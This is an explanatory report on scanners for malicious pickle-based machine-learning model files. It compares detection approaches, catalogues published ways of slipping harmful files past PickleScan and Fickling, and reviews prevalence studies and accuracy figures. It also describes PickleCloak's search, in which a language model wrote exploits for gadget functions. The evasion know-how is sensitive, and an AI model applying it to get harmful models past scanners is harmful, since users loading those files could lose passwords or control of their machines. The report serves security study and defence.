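This is the only design so far that gets the right answer, and it does so using knowledge about YOLO that isn't in the file. It also relies on the name `Detect` referring to the usual class on the user's machine. Somebody also has to decide, for each library, which uses are normal. Ohayon and colleagues describe JFrog's scanner as proprietary, so outsiders can't examine those decisions in its code.

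### ModelTracer: watching the file load

A different approach is to load the file and record what happens. Casey and colleagues built a tool for this, which later researchers call ModelTracer. It loads the model inside a Docker container, an isolated environment that protects the rest of the machine, and makes two recordings:

- One uses a tracing feature of Python to record calls to Python functions.
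- The other uses `strace`, a Linux tool, to record system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system.

The researchers needed both because much of a machine-learning library is compiled code, which Python's tracing feature cannot follow. Recording starts just before the model loads and stops just after.

ModelTracer then searches the recordings for a fixed set of suspicious calls. These include the system calls `socket` and `connect`, which programs use to communicate over a network; `execve`, which starts another program; and `chmod`, which changes a file's permissions. The others are the Python functions `exec` and `eval`. ModelTracer writes any matches to a file for a person to review. In the study, one researcher judged whether the behaviour was malicious, and a more experienced one checked the result.

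The test file's call to `getattr` should not appear in the recordings, because Python looks up the method in memory without making any of the listed system calls. A hostile file that used `getattr` to reach a command-running function, and then called that function, would produce an `execve`. ModelTracer can therefore tell the two files apart, which the denylists can't do, and it needs no list of imports.

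ModelTracer can still flag the test file for an unrelated reason. Of the 86 files it flagged in the study, 72 had only opened a socket connected to the same machine and immediately closed it. The researchers concluded that this was probably a harmless test of the computer's networking software. If a library that the test file needs does the same when Python imports it, ModelTracer will flag the file. If the YOLO library is missing from the container, the file won't load, so there will be nothing to judge. Casey and colleagues ran into missing libraries in another part of their study, when they inserted their own test code into models.

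ModelTracer uses a denylist of behaviour. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) used an allowlist instead. They reasoned that ordinary programs vary widely in what they do, but loading one PyTorch model is much like loading another, so a short list of expected actions should be enough. To build the list, their tool, RE-MOAT, ran 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 more from Hugging Face. The researchers checked each new kind of action by hand before adding it. They made separate lists for different libraries and for loading and using a model, each with 4 to 21 entries.

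RE-MOAT defines an action by its details as well as its type. Reading the file `model.pt` and reading the system's list of user accounts are both file reads, but only the first is on the list for loading a model. Any recorded action that isn't on the list counts as a violation. To avoid false alarms like the 72 sockets, RE-MOAT imports the main library and completes its setup before recording begins. It also records what happens when the model processes an input, because some attacks don't run until then.

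Like any test run, a recording shows only what a file did on one machine at one time.

### SafePickle: counting opcodes

SafePickle, the scanner by Ohayon and colleagues, uses neither names nor behaviour. It counts how often each opcode occurs in the pickle and divides by the total number of opcodes:

*share of opcode i = (number of times opcode i occurs) / (number of opcodes in the file)*

SafePickle represents a file by the percentage of its opcodes that are of each type, which lets it compare files of very different lengths. For example, the 108-byte pickle from Python's tests has 25 opcodes, including three GLOBAL (12%), one REDUCE (4%) and eight BINPUT (32%).

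A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, turns this list into a verdict. The researchers trained classifiers on 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face. To label the files, they used Fickling to convert each one to Python and looked for operations that loading a model doesn't require. Their most accurate classifier on this collection was a random forest, a set of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether REDUCE's share is above a certain value, and labels the file harmless or malicious. The forest then combines the trees' answers. The researchers also tried methods that learn only from harmless files and flag any file that differs too much from them.

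In the test file, the `getattr` call contributes a few opcodes among many thousands, and SafePickle doesn't use the name `getattr`. Its verdict depends on whether the file's overall opcode proportions are closer to those of the harmless or the malicious files in the training data, so the call alone isn't enough to predict it. But changing only the name in a GLOBAL instruction, such as `_reconstructor` in the 108-byte example, doesn't change any of the percentages, so it can't change the verdict.

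So it isn't obvious why the method should work. It may work partly because of how people make malicious files. In Hugging Face's example, a tool inserted the extra call using opcodes from the oldest version of the format, in front of data that Python had written in a newer version, protocol 4. Python itself would not normally produce this mixture, and a classifier can learn to detect it. But the mixture is evidence about the tool that made the file, and a harmless file made in an unusual way could look similar. Ohayon and colleagues leave for future work the question of how well SafePickle works against attackers who deliberately alter the proportions.

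The method doesn't rely on a list of names that needs updating whenever somebody finds a new dangerous function, and it doesn't require the model's library. It is also fast. The random forest took under a millisecond per file on average, compared with 168 milliseconds for PickleScan.

### Antivirus engines

General antivirus software mostly relies on signatures, which are byte patterns or hashes taken from malware that analysts have already examined. It reports an infection if a file matches one. This works well for known malware in any format, but a pickle with a new payload may not match any signature.

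ClamAV, an open-source engine from Cisco, has scanned files on Hugging Face for years. In August 2025, Cisco announced that ClamAV could detect unsafe deserialization in common model files, including `.pt` and `.pkl` files. The statement on Hugging Face's pickle page that ClamAV does not cover pickle exploits is therefore out of date. Version 1.5 can also identify a file as an AI model, which lets Cisco write signatures that apply only to models.

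VirusTotal collects results from dozens of antivirus engines. A user can upload a file or look up its digest. When Ohayon and colleagues tested the service, they sent only digests and counted a file as malicious if any engine had ever flagged it. With this method, a file that nobody has submitted before has no detections on record, even if it is malicious.

### What Hugging Face runs and what users see

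As of June 2026, Digregorio and colleagues list five sources of scan results on Hugging Face: ClamAV, VirusTotal, Hugging Face's own scan of pickle imports, and scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. They identify Protect AI's scanner as ModelScan, but Hugging Face's documentation page *Third-party scanner* names Guardian, a product that Protect AI sells to companies. Guardian probably does more than compare names with a list, since Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* describes an update that lets its pickle scanner examine the paths that code in a file could take.

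Scanning starts whenever somebody saves a change to a repository, and can take a few minutes. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a file with no badge may be waiting for a scan or undergoing one, or it may have caused an error. A missing badge therefore doesn't mean that a file is safe. If a scanner finds even one unsafe file, Hugging Face displays a warning for the whole repository and advises the owner to remove the file. Each file's page shows the results from the separate scanners and, since October 2025, a link to the public report from VirusTotal (2025).

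Clean results from several scanners are weaker evidence than they seem, because the scanners overlap. ClamAV is one of the engines VirusTotal uses, so the same signatures can affect both results. VirusTotal was also adding support for PickleScan and ModelScan when it announced the partnership. If a dangerous function is missing from one denylist, there is a fair chance it is missing from another.

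Scanners can also disagree about the same file. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, the documentation for its scanner, warns that Hugging Face may mark a model as dangerous when JFrog does not, and vice versa. A scanner that checks only the function's name could flag the `getattr` file, while one that also checks the argument could pass it. A user who saw only the two labels wouldn't know why they differed.

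Hugging Face leaves the decision to the user. It considered banning pickles or doing nothing, but chose to keep them with warnings, partly because many people use them for tests and other low-risk work. The intermediate label, "suspicious", is the hardest to act on. In March 2025, JFrog counted more than 28,000 models with this label, including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month. Many had it because they contained a Lambda layer, a feature of Keras models that can hold arbitrary Python code. JFrog, which was promoting its own scanner, argued that users had learned to ignore the label.

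A user who takes the verdict seriously has to check whether the model's library normally uses each unfamiliar import, as Kellas and colleagues did for `ner-english-fast`.

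## In what ways have scanners missed harmful files?

A harmful file that a scanner marks as clean can steal a user's passwords, which is worse than the time lost to a false alarm. Since early 2025, researchers have published dozens of ways to get such a file past PickleScan or Fickling. Each published flaw has at least one identifier. Identifiers that start with CVE come from an international catalogue of software flaws, and those that start with GHSA come from GitHub, where both tools' developers keep their code. The records usually list the version that fixed the flaw, so readers can check how much each fix achieved.

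The flaws have four main causes:

- The scanner's list lacks a function that can do the same harm as one on the list.
- The scanner and the loader interpret the same bytes differently.
- The harmful pickle is inside a container that the scanner never opens.
- The scanner's own code has an error, so a check that should catch the file doesn't work.

Some harmful files exploit more than one of these.

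### Functions missing from the list

Many functions in Python's standard library run code or start other programs for legitimate reasons. For example, a tool that measures how fast code runs has to run it, and so does a debugger. An attacker who can't use `eval` without setting off the scanner may be able to use one of these functions instead. Security researchers call a function that can be misused this way a gadget.

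OSV, an open database of software flaws, recorded an early example in February 2025 in *CVE-2025-1716* (2025). PickleScan's denylist did not include pip, Python's package installer, so a model could install a malicious package from PyPI and still pass the scan. PickleScan 0.0.21 fixed this.

After that fix, more gaps kept turning up close to earlier ones. vuln.today's *Picklescan*, a page that collects the CVE records for the tool, lists eight for functions in the small code editor that comes with Python and five for one NumPy module. In August 2025, PickleScan 0.0.29 blocked two methods of a class that measures the speed of programs. A function outside that class, in the same module, does the same job, and PickleScan did not catch it until version 1.0.4, in 2026.

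Version 1.0.4 also fixed a much worse omission, GHSA-vvpj-8cmc-gx39. The denylist lacked a function that takes a name as text and returns the function with that name. A pickle could use it to obtain any function on the denylist without importing that function directly. According to GitLab, this could bypass every entry on the list, and the flaw has the maximum severity score of 10. PickleScan's maintainers already knew that `getattr` was dangerous for much the same reason, but the list contained only the functions someone had thought to add.

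What a scanner lists also depends on what its developers consider harmful. PickleScan's list focused on functions that run code or commands. stack.watch's *Picklescan Mmaitre314 Picklescan* describes a flaw, fixed in version 0.0.35, that let a pickle read a private file and send its contents to a web address, using two functions that many legitimate programs need. Another flaw, fixed in version 1.0.1, let a pickle create empty files. An empty file can do damage because some programs won't run if a file with a certain name exists.

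Fickling's denylist has had similar gaps. GitLab's *GHSA-5hwf-rc88-82xm* (2026), published on 4 March, describes three standard-library modules that can run commands but were missing from the list. PickleScan's list lacked the same three until version 1.0.4, so both tools could have passed the same harmful file. OSV's *CVE-2026-14534* (2026), published on 4 July, describes three more modules that Fickling missed in versions up to 0.1.10, and attributes the flaw to the same root cause as three earlier ones.

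The usual fix is to add the missing name to the denylist. When someone reported that another module could start a program, Fickling's maintainers added the whole module, according to a copy of their assessment on Vulners. They also pointed out that an attacker had only limited control over the program it started. Listing a whole module is better than listing one function because it also covers functions that nobody has examined. But neither protects against dangerous modules that aren't yet on the list, and Python's libraries gain new functions all the time. An allowlist would prevent this kind of failure, but it would also reject many harmless models.

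### Files that the scanner and the loader read differently

A scanner reads model files with its own code, which may behave differently from the loader's. If the scanner fails to read a file that the loader can load, even a perfect denylist won't help it detect harmful code there.

In the best-known case, the security company ReversingLabs found malicious code in two models on Hugging Face that the site had not marked as unsafe. The company published the case in February 2025 and named the technique nullifAI. Both models were PyTorch files, and the pickle inside each began with instructions to open a reverse shell, which adapted to the victim's operating system and connected to a fixed internet address. The pickle was broken shortly after these instructions, so nothing could read it to the end.

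The files were also compressed in the 7z format instead of zip, PyTorch's default, so PyTorch's normal loading function could not open them. ReversingLabs thought this was probably why PickleScan had not flagged them. The format also made the models less dangerous, because a victim would have had to unpack them some other way before the code could run. The models didn't imitate a popular model or use a misleading name, and ReversingLabs judged that somebody was probably testing a technique.

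The researchers then tested whether the damage to the pickle alone would have fooled PickleScan. They made two pickles, identical except for one byte, that created a small text file when loaded. One pickle was valid and the other had an error just before the end. PickleScan flagged the valid one. For the broken one, it displayed an error but gave no warning about the dangerous function. Loading the broken pickle also ended in an error, but only after the pickle had created the text file.

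ReversingLabs explains the difference by the order in which the two programs work. PickleScan first checked that the pickle was valid, and looked for dangerous functions only if it was. The Pickle Machine executes each opcode as it reads it, so it runs everything that comes before the damaged part of the file.

ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January. Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours and changed PickleScan to identify threats in broken pickles. This fix was broader than adding another name to PickleScan's list of dangerous functions, because it applies to every function on the list. But it only addressed damage to the pickle itself, and researchers soon found that oddities in the surrounding zip archive had the same effect.

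A zip archive stores each file's name twice, once next to the file's contents and once in a directory for the whole archive. According to stack.watch, if the two names differed, PickleScan stopped with an error, but PyTorch still loaded the model. This flaw is CVE-2025-1944, published on 10 March 2025. CVE-2025-1945, published the same day, concerns settings in the zip headers that could hide a pickle from PickleScan while PyTorch could still load it. PickleScan 0.0.23 fixed both flaws.

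Two more such flaws followed on 17 September 2025. In one, CVE-2025-10156, an incorrect checksum (a number stored in the archive to help programs detect damage) made PickleScan halt without examining the contents. The other, CVE-2025-10155, meant that PickleScan versions up to 0.0.30 could miss the contents of an ordinary pickle if its name ended in an extension associated with PyTorch.

PickleScan 1.0.3, from 2026, fixed a subtler disagreement between PickleScan and PyTorch. Some PyTorch files contain a number that identifies them. PickleScan looked for this number among the opcodes without executing them, whereas PyTorch obtained it by unpickling. According to vuln.today's description of CVE-2026-53875, an attacker could make a file for which the two methods gave different results, and PickleScan would then report the file as clean.

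Each of these fixes removed one difference between how the scanner and the loader read files. To remove them all, a scanner would have to read files with exactly the same code as the loader, in whatever version the user has installed. An easier precaution is to treat any file that the scanner cannot read properly as unsafe. Anyone who uses PickleScan in an automated system can do part of this by blocking files whose scan failed, as well as those it flags. This should stop damaged files that make the scanner report an error, but not files that it misreads without reporting one.

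### Containers the scanner never opens

The 7z archives in the nullifAI case illustrate a simpler problem, which is that a scanner can only inspect the pickles it finds. PickleScan originally identified pickles by their file extensions. CVE-2025-1889, published on 3 March 2025, describes how a model could contain a second, malicious pickle with an unusual extension, which PickleScan would skip. PickleScan 0.0.22 fixed this.

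File extensions are only part of the difficulty, because a pickle can also be nested inside several layers of compression or archiving, as in Joblib's compressed files or NeMo's archives. A scanner needs more code for each new combination of layers. Without that code, it may report nothing, which a user can easily mistake for a clean result. A scanner could avoid all of these misses by rejecting any format it doesn't recognise, but a hub that accepts files of every kind would then have to reject many harmless ones.

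Fickling has had an equivalent problem when it runs inside the program it protects. One of its settings is supposed to check every pickle before the program loads it, but a program can start unpickling in several ways. GitLab's list of Fickling advisories, as of March 2026, includes a flaw that left three of these ways unchecked. A malicious pickle loaded through any of the three would run even though the user had turned on protection for the whole program.

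### Errors in the scanner's own logic

Even a scanner with the right list, looking at the right file, can miss a dangerous call because of an ordinary programming mistake.

An off-by-one error made PickleScan skip the first position in a pickle when it searched for the two strings that STACK_GLOBAL uses as names. If one of the strings was there, PickleScan hit an unexpected error and didn't flag the import, even if the import was on the denylist. GitLab lists the flaw as GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr and says it affects all versions before 0.0.27. Snyk's *picklescan vulnerabilities* page lists August 2025 as the release date of version 0.0.27.

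PickleScan also compared module names too strictly. Python modules can contain submodules, whose names begin with the name of the parent. PickleScan looked only for the exact names on its denylist, so a pickle could import something dangerous from a submodule of a listed module without being matched. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-153* (2025) dates this flaw, also known as CVE-2025-10157, to 17 September 2025 and gives 0.0.30 as the last affected version. Correcting the comparison covers the submodules of every listed module at once, so it helps much more than adding a single entry.

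Fickling can also miss harmful calls because it translates the pickle into a Python program and applies its rules to the translation, so the rules miss any call that the translation leaves out. GitLab's *GHSA-mxhj-88fx-4pcv* (2026), from 24 February, describes an opcode whose calls Fickling did not record properly. If the pickle then discarded the result, the call disappeared from the translated program. An advisory published the next day, GitLab's *GHSA-mhc9-48gj-9gp3* (2026), describes a flaw in which adding one common instruction after a call removed every warning. Fickling then gave a verdict of LIKELY_SAFE to files that opened network connections or set up a server on the victim's machine.

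That flaw affected all five ways of getting a verdict from Fickling, and version 0.1.8 fixed it. GitLab classifies it as an incomplete list, probably because the denylist did not cover these functions. If so, of Fickling's several rules, only the one about unused results had been catching them. The extra instruction used the result, so that rule no longer applied and the file got a clean verdict.

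The most instructive error disabled Fickling's allowlist. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2150* (2026), published on 4 July and also known as CVE-2026-14535, describes how two of Fickling's checks interfered with each other:

1. Fickling keeps a shared record of the pieces of code it has already reported, so that it does not report the same thing twice.
2. One check looks for imports that are known to be unsafe. It added every import it examined to the shared record, including those it found nothing wrong with.
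3. The allowlist check runs afterwards and skips anything in the record. Since every import was already there, it skipped them all.

As a result, Fickling never compared any import with the allowlist. A pickle could use any standard-library module not on the denylist and still be rated LIKELY_SAFE. Fickling's loading function, which checks a file and loads it if the verdict is good enough, would then have executed the pickle. NVD's *CVE-2026-14535 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, states that each check worked correctly in isolation.

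The allowlist check was meant to catch whatever the denylist missed. It should have caught the three unlisted modules in the other Fickling flaw that OSV published on 4 July. Version 0.1.12 fixed the check. The fix restores protection for every import, so it does far more than another denylist entry would, but the same code could still contain a different mistake.

### PickleCloak: searching for failures systematically

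Most of these flaws were discovered one at a time, so it was unclear how many remained. In August 2025, Liu and colleagues tried to find out with PickleCloak, a set of methods for discovering weaknesses in bulk. They tested these weaknesses on four scanners in real-world use.

The researchers first looked for routes by which a model file can reach pickle. They had already searched library source code for chains of function calls that end in unpickling. They read the code along each chain, noted any step that unpacked, decompressed or decoded the data, and built test files to confirm that the route worked. They found 22 routes in five frameworks, and all four scanners missed 19 of them. An attacker who uses one of these routes may not need a clever gadget, because a scanner that never reaches the pickle cannot detect even an obvious call to `eval`.

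The researchers also looked for places where unexpected input would make a scanner stop or crash. They found nine and built a file to trigger each one, a technique they named Exception-Oriented Programming. Seven of the nine files got past all four scanners. The broken pickles in the nullifAI case worked on the same principle, so the fix that followed evidently left many similar weaknesses.

The third search was for gadgets, in Python's built-in modules and in widely used libraries. It had three stages:

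1. A program traced how data moves through each function, to find functions that might pass an attacker's input to a dangerous operation.
2. A language model read the promising candidates, reasoned about what they did, and wrote code to exploit them.
3. PickleCloak ran this code to check that the exploit really worked.

This produced 133 working gadgets. Nearly all of them got past most of the scanners, and 89%, or about 118, got past the best one. The figure shows how little protection a scanner gives against an attacker who is trying to avoid it. It doesn't measure the share of all malicious models that the best scanner misses, because the researchers were looking for functions that scanners might not recognize, whereas an attacker who isn't expecting a scanner may just call `eval`.

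Using a language model also reduces the work of finding gadgets. Finding one by hand means reading a lot of library code, most of it useless to an attacker. PickleCloak automates both the reading and the testing. The language model can be wrong often without much harm to the results, because a bad suggestion fails when PickleCloak runs it. Anyone with a similar tool could repeat the search whenever a new version of a library comes out.

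Scanner developers can run such searches too, and they would probably find many omissions before an attacker did. But they have to block every gadget they find, publish a new version, and wait for users to install it, while an attacker needs only one gadget that the victim's version doesn't cover. Making these searches easier therefore helps both sides, but it helps the attacker more as long as scanners rely on denylists. An allowlist excludes newly discovered gadgets unless they were already on it.

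### How the developers responded

Liu and colleagues reported their findings to the developers concerned, and NVIDIA, Keras, Protect AI and PickleScan acknowledged them. Protect AI also paid a $6,000 reward through a programme for flaws in model files. At least some of the work led to changes. GCVE's *GHSA-6556-fwc2-fg2p* (2025), a PickleScan advisory dated 30 December, credits Tong Liu, the study's first author, and another researcher.

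In its *Security Policy* for Fickling, Trail of Bits asks researchers to demonstrate a bypass with something harmless, such as printing a line of text, and to report it privately. After releasing a fix, the company publishes the report unchanged, with its own assessment at the top. The policy excludes bypasses of the rule about unused results, which suggests that the company considers the rule a useful hint but expects attackers to get around it.

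That openness also helps attackers, because a published report shows them how to fool any copy of the scanner that nobody has updated. RadicalNotion.AI's *mmaitre314 picklescan Vulnerabilities* counts 58 CVE records for PickleScan and finds public exploit code for 54 of them. None of the 58 is in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. This is mildly reassuring, but people are less likely to notice an attack when the scanner fails to flag it.

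### How many flaws there are, and how old

Of PickleScan's 58 CVE records, eight date from 2025 (six on vuln.today and two more on stack.watch), and the other 50 were published between 17 June and 4 July 2026. These dates make PickleScan seem to have got much worse in 2026, but comparing the fixed versions with Snyk's release dates gives almost the opposite picture.

| PickleScan CVE records | 2025 | 2026, to 4 July |
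|---|---|---|
| By date of publication | 8 | 50 |
| By date of the version that fixed the flaw | 51 | 7 |

Of the 50 records from 2026, 43 concern flaws that PickleScan's maintainers had fixed by 27 December 2025, when they released version 0.0.34. For example, GitLab's *GHSA-f54q-57x4-jg88* (2025), dated 26 August 2025, describes a function that PickleScan had not been blocking. Version 0.0.29 blocked it the same day, but the flaw did not receive a public CVE record, CVE-2025-71359, until 4 July 2026, more than ten months later. The surge in June and July consisted mostly of such late records for flaws that had already been fixed. vuln.today attributes many of them to VulnCheck, a security company.

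The delay still matters to some users, because many organisations rely on automatic tools to warn them about software with known flaws. Before June 2026, a tool that checked only CVE records could have warned them about only eight of PickleScan's flaws.

Fickling's flaws are harder to count because many have only a GitHub identifier. GitLab's list had 12 entries in March 2026, all apparently from that year, and OSV published two more in July. Two others have CVE numbers from 2025. That makes 14 for the first seven months of 2026 and two for 2025. CVELogic's *trailofbits fickling CVE Vulnerabilities (7)* includes only seven because it covers only CVE records and predates the two from July.

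Severity scores are also hard to compare. GitLab rates the Fickling flaw that removed every warning 4.7 out of 10, while OSV rates the disabled allowlist check 9.8, although either could let a harmful file pass as safe. The scores differ partly because a scanner's mistake does damage only if someone loads the file, and the people who assign the scores make different assumptions about what happens next.

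A scanner with many published flaws isn't necessarily worse than its rivals. Researchers can read the code of PickleScan and Fickling, and both projects publish the reports they receive, while a company that sells a closed scanner may fix similar mistakes without telling anyone. A short list of flaws may only mean that nobody has looked very hard. In January 2026, when PickleScan 1.0.0 was the newest version, Snyk's page listed no known vulnerabilities in it. By July, six had CVE records.

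## How common are malicious pickle models, and how often are scanners wrong about them?

The published flaws show that attackers can get past scanners, but not how many attackers try or how well scanners do on the files people download. Researchers have searched Hugging Face for malicious models and run scanners on files they had already sorted into harmful and harmless. Both sets of results depend heavily on which files the researchers chose.

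### Searches of Hugging Face

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, describe a search of 705,991 models with a tool they named MalHug. It ran for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face inside Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. MalHug examines a PyTorch model in four steps:

1. It takes `data.pkl` out of the archive and looks for opcodes that can import or call something.
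2. It uses Fickling to turn the pickle into a Python syntax tree, and extracts suspicious code from the arguments of the calls.
3. It traces how data moves through this code. For example, a path from the user's login name to a network connection suggests theft.
4. It searches the code for text that is typical of malicious commands, because some of these commands aren't written in Python.

Experienced researchers then reviewed the results by hand and counted 91 malicious models, published between March 2022 and June 2024. Of these, 76 were pickles and 15 were Keras models with Lambda layers. That is about one in every 7,800 repositories, but 133,058 of the repositories contained no model, and many others used formats that can't execute code. The site had about 363,000 models in pickle-based formats, so roughly one pickle model in 4,800 was malicious.

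Casey and colleagues found a higher rate with ModelTracer, 14 malicious files among 12,973, or about one in 930. They also checked 383 randomly chosen files by hand and found nothing malicious, but a sample of that size would probably contain no malicious files even if one file in a thousand were malicious. The rate of one in 930 is also imprecise because it is based on only 14 files, and a single person can change such a small count a lot. For example, one user uploaded ten of the 91 models that Zhao and colleagues found.

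Security companies have published larger numbers, but most of these are counts of unconfirmed alarms. By 1 April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories and reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. In a smaller scan of over 400,000 models, Protect AI found 3,354 that used functions able to run arbitrary code, and Hugging Face's own scans had not marked 1,347 of them as unsafe. Such functions can have innocent uses, so neither figure is a count of malware. In March 2025, JFrog described 25 models on Hugging Face as "zero-day malicious", which usually means that nobody had identified the threat before.

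### What the malicious models did

Zhao and colleagues sorted the malicious code mainly into remote control, theft of sensitive information, and proofs of concept, which are demonstrations that do no direct harm. So not all of the 91 models were criminal attacks.

It can be hard to tell a demonstration from an attack. The user with ten models had labelled them for research use and warned people not to download them. But the models opened reverse shells to real servers, at addresses in countries including Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland, and the code in at least one worked on both Windows and other systems. Zhao and colleagues counted all ten as malicious. Two of their other detailed examples were in dataset loading scripts, which are ordinary Python programs that prepare data for use, rather than in pickles. One stole passwords from the Chrome browser, and the other reported details of the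 victim's computer.

*Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes another group of flagged models on Hugging Face. About 20% of them opened a reverse shell, and around half could hijack objects on the user's device. Many appeared to come from a South Korean research network, so security researchers may have made them.

### Why the counts are minimums

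Zhao and colleagues could not examine about 55,000 models because the owners had restricted access. They also saw only models that were still on Hugging Face, which removes malicious models that people report. One well-known uploader's account was already gone. They found the highest rates of malicious models in the first half of 2024, and Kellas and colleagues cite the study as evidence of a fivefold rise in attacks in one year. Removals could explain part of this apparent growth, because older malicious models had had more time to disappear.

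The tools also miss some malicious files. MalHug looks for listed functions, so it may miss a pickle that uses an unlisted gadget. ModelTracer caught only about half of the malicious files in a later test. If it did equally well in its original search, the 12,973 files contained about 27 malicious ones instead of 14. Zhao and colleagues found no models that disguised their code to avoid analysis, but they acknowledged that some might exist. A search like theirs would be least likely to find such models.

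### ModelScan and ModelTracer on known malware

To measure how often a scanner is wrong, researchers need files they already know to be harmless or malicious. Kellas and colleagues used their 252 popular models as the harmless group. They checked scanner reports on these models and looked into unexpected imports, but admitted that some of the models could still be malicious. For the malicious group, they used the same 84 files they used to test loaders.

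| Tool | Malicious files caught | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | 44 | 40 (47.6%) | 0 (0%) |

A scanner's false negative rate is the share of malicious files it misses, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless files it flags. One passage of the study states that ModelScan had no false positives, but the study's table lists 16.

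ModelScan missed nine files. Five used functions that were not on its denylist, and three loaded their harmful part from elsewhere while running. The ninth had its harmful instructions after an early STOP opcode. ModelScan stopped reading there, but so does the Pickle Machine, so loading the file normally would do no harm. ModelTracer mostly missed files that read or wrote data on the victim's disk, because its list of suspicious behaviour leaves out ordinary file access.

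These results probably overstate how well the scanners work. Nearly all the malicious files came from earlier searches, so the test contained almost no malware of the kind that searches overlook. Some came from Casey and colleagues' search, so ModelTracer was tested partly on files it had already detected. The sample was also so small that, even if the 84 files had been a random selection of malware, ModelScan's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 19%.

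### Attacks made for the test

Pradhan and colleagues tested scanners on new attacks in July 2026. Their harmless group was 3,000 of the most-liked text-generation models on Hugging Face, excluding any the site's scanners had flagged. For the malicious group, they took 1,000 other popular models and made three versions of each, each with a different kind of attack. They checked that every altered model still loaded and that its payload worked.

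All three attacks need something besides the model file:

- **Package:** the pickle calls a package from PyPI that can run commands, and the victim has to install this package.
- **Code file:** the model comes with a separate file of Python code, which the victim has to download too.
- **Tampered class:** the victim has to install a package that replaces a trusted Python class with an altered version. The pickle then refers to the class by its usual, trusted name.

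The package and code-file attacks also require the victim to switch off PyTorch's weights-only loader, but the tampered-class attack does not. The table shows how many of the 1,000 malicious files of each kind the tools caught, and how many of the 3,000 harmless files they flagged.

| Tool | Package | Code file | Tampered class | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
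| ModelScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,834 |
| ModelTracer | 907 | 953 | 821 | 0 |
| Weights-only loader | 1,000 | 1,000 | 39 | 54 |

Fickling caught every malicious model, but it also flagged 94.5% of the harmless ones, so its alarms were almost useless for telling the two apart. PyTorch's weights-only loader permits the names that most often caused these false alarms.

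The zeros for PickleScan depend partly on whether a vague warning counts as catching a file. Pradhan and colleagues also uploaded a few examples to Hugging Face, where PickleScan rated the package and code-file attacks as "suspicious" but gave no warning about the tampered class. The site's other four scanners did not flag any of the three.

The tampered-class attack was the hardest to catch, but it also requires the most from the victim, who must install the attacker's package. Once installed, the package's hostile code could do harm without a model. Because the attack depends on that package, it fails on machines without it, and a scanner that checks only the pickle can't detect it.

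The attack is still realistic, because some model pages list extra packages for users to install. Pradhan and colleagues found 31 files listing required packages in the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories, so about 1% of these models have one.

### SafePickle and the F1 score

A scanner can avoid all false negatives by flagging everything, or all false positives by flagging nothing, so researchers often combine the two kinds of error in one number, the F1 score. It is calculated from precision, the share of flagged files that are malicious, and recall, the share of malicious files that the scanner flags:

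*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

A perfect scanner has an F1 score of 100%, but the score also depends on the proportion of test files that are malicious. In Ohayon and colleagues' collection, 79 of the 727 files were malicious. A scanner that flagged all 727 would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 10.9% and an F1 score of 19.6%. If half of the files had been malicious, the same useless scanner would have had an F1 score of 67%.

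Ohayon and colleagues reported an F1 score of 90.01% for SafePickle, their classifier that counts opcodes. On the same files, Fickling scored 62.75%, PickleScan 19.15%, ModelScan 18.66%, VirusTotal 14.04% and ClamAV 7.23%.

SafePickle's lead is smaller than it appears from these numbers. The researchers used most of the collection for training and the rest for testing, and the published percentages fit a test group of 16 malicious and 130 harmless files. SafePickle caught 14 of the 16 and wrongly flagged four of the 130, which gives an F1 score of 82.4%. The reported 90.01% is the average of this score and a second F1 score, 97.7%, which measures how well SafePickle recognised harmless files. PickleScan's and ClamAV's scores match the ordinary calculation, without averaging. Averaging would raise ClamAV's score from 7% to about 51%, even though it caught only three of the 79 malicious files.

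SafePickle still scores highest, at 82.4%, but that result is based on 16 malicious files. The classifier was also trained on only about 63 malicious examples, all from one website. It may have learned patterns specific to a few uploaders or tools more than features malicious pickles share.

Ohayon and colleagues tested this by running the trained classifier, SafePickle, on Kellas and colleagues' collection. It caught 93.0% of the malicious files but flagged 39.2% of the harmless ones. PickleScan did better, catching 97.2% and flagging 7.5%. The loader built by Kellas and colleagues also did better than SafePickle on both measures, but its reported F1 score is lower, at 76.09% against 81.22%. This is impossible if the researchers scored both tools in the same way on the same files.

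SafePickle caught all nine files that Ohayon and colleagues made by following the PickleCloak study, while the other scanners failed on nearly everything except a plain pickle. The nine files differ mainly in how the pickle is compressed or archived, so the test shows only that SafePickle can find pickles inside unusual containers. SafePickle also caught all five files in a test on real malware, while PickleScan and ModelScan caught four each.

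### Why the results differ between studies

Depending on the study, ModelScan appears to catch almost everything or nothing. Each cell in the table gives the share of malicious files the scanner caught, followed by the share of harmless files it flagged.

| Test | ModelScan | PickleScan | Fickling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kellas and colleagues, own collection | 89.3% / 6.3% | not tested | not tested |
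| Ohayon and colleagues, same collection | 100% / 100% | 97.2% / 7.5% | 88.2% / 42.9% |
| Ohayon and colleagues, own collection | 100% / 100% | 97.5% / 100% | 57.1% / 14.3% |
| Pradhan and colleagues, new attacks | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 94.5% |
| Pradhan and colleagues, malware from MalHug | 98.8% / not tested | 98.8% / not tested | 100% / not tested |

The choice of malicious files has the largest effect on a scanner's measured detection rate. PickleScan and ModelScan each caught 84 of 85 real malicious files that MalHug had found, but none of the 3,000 that Pradhan and colleagues made. The first result is a reasonable measure of how well the scanners detect malware that people have already discovered, and the second of how well they detect attacks designed to evade them by someone who knows how they work.

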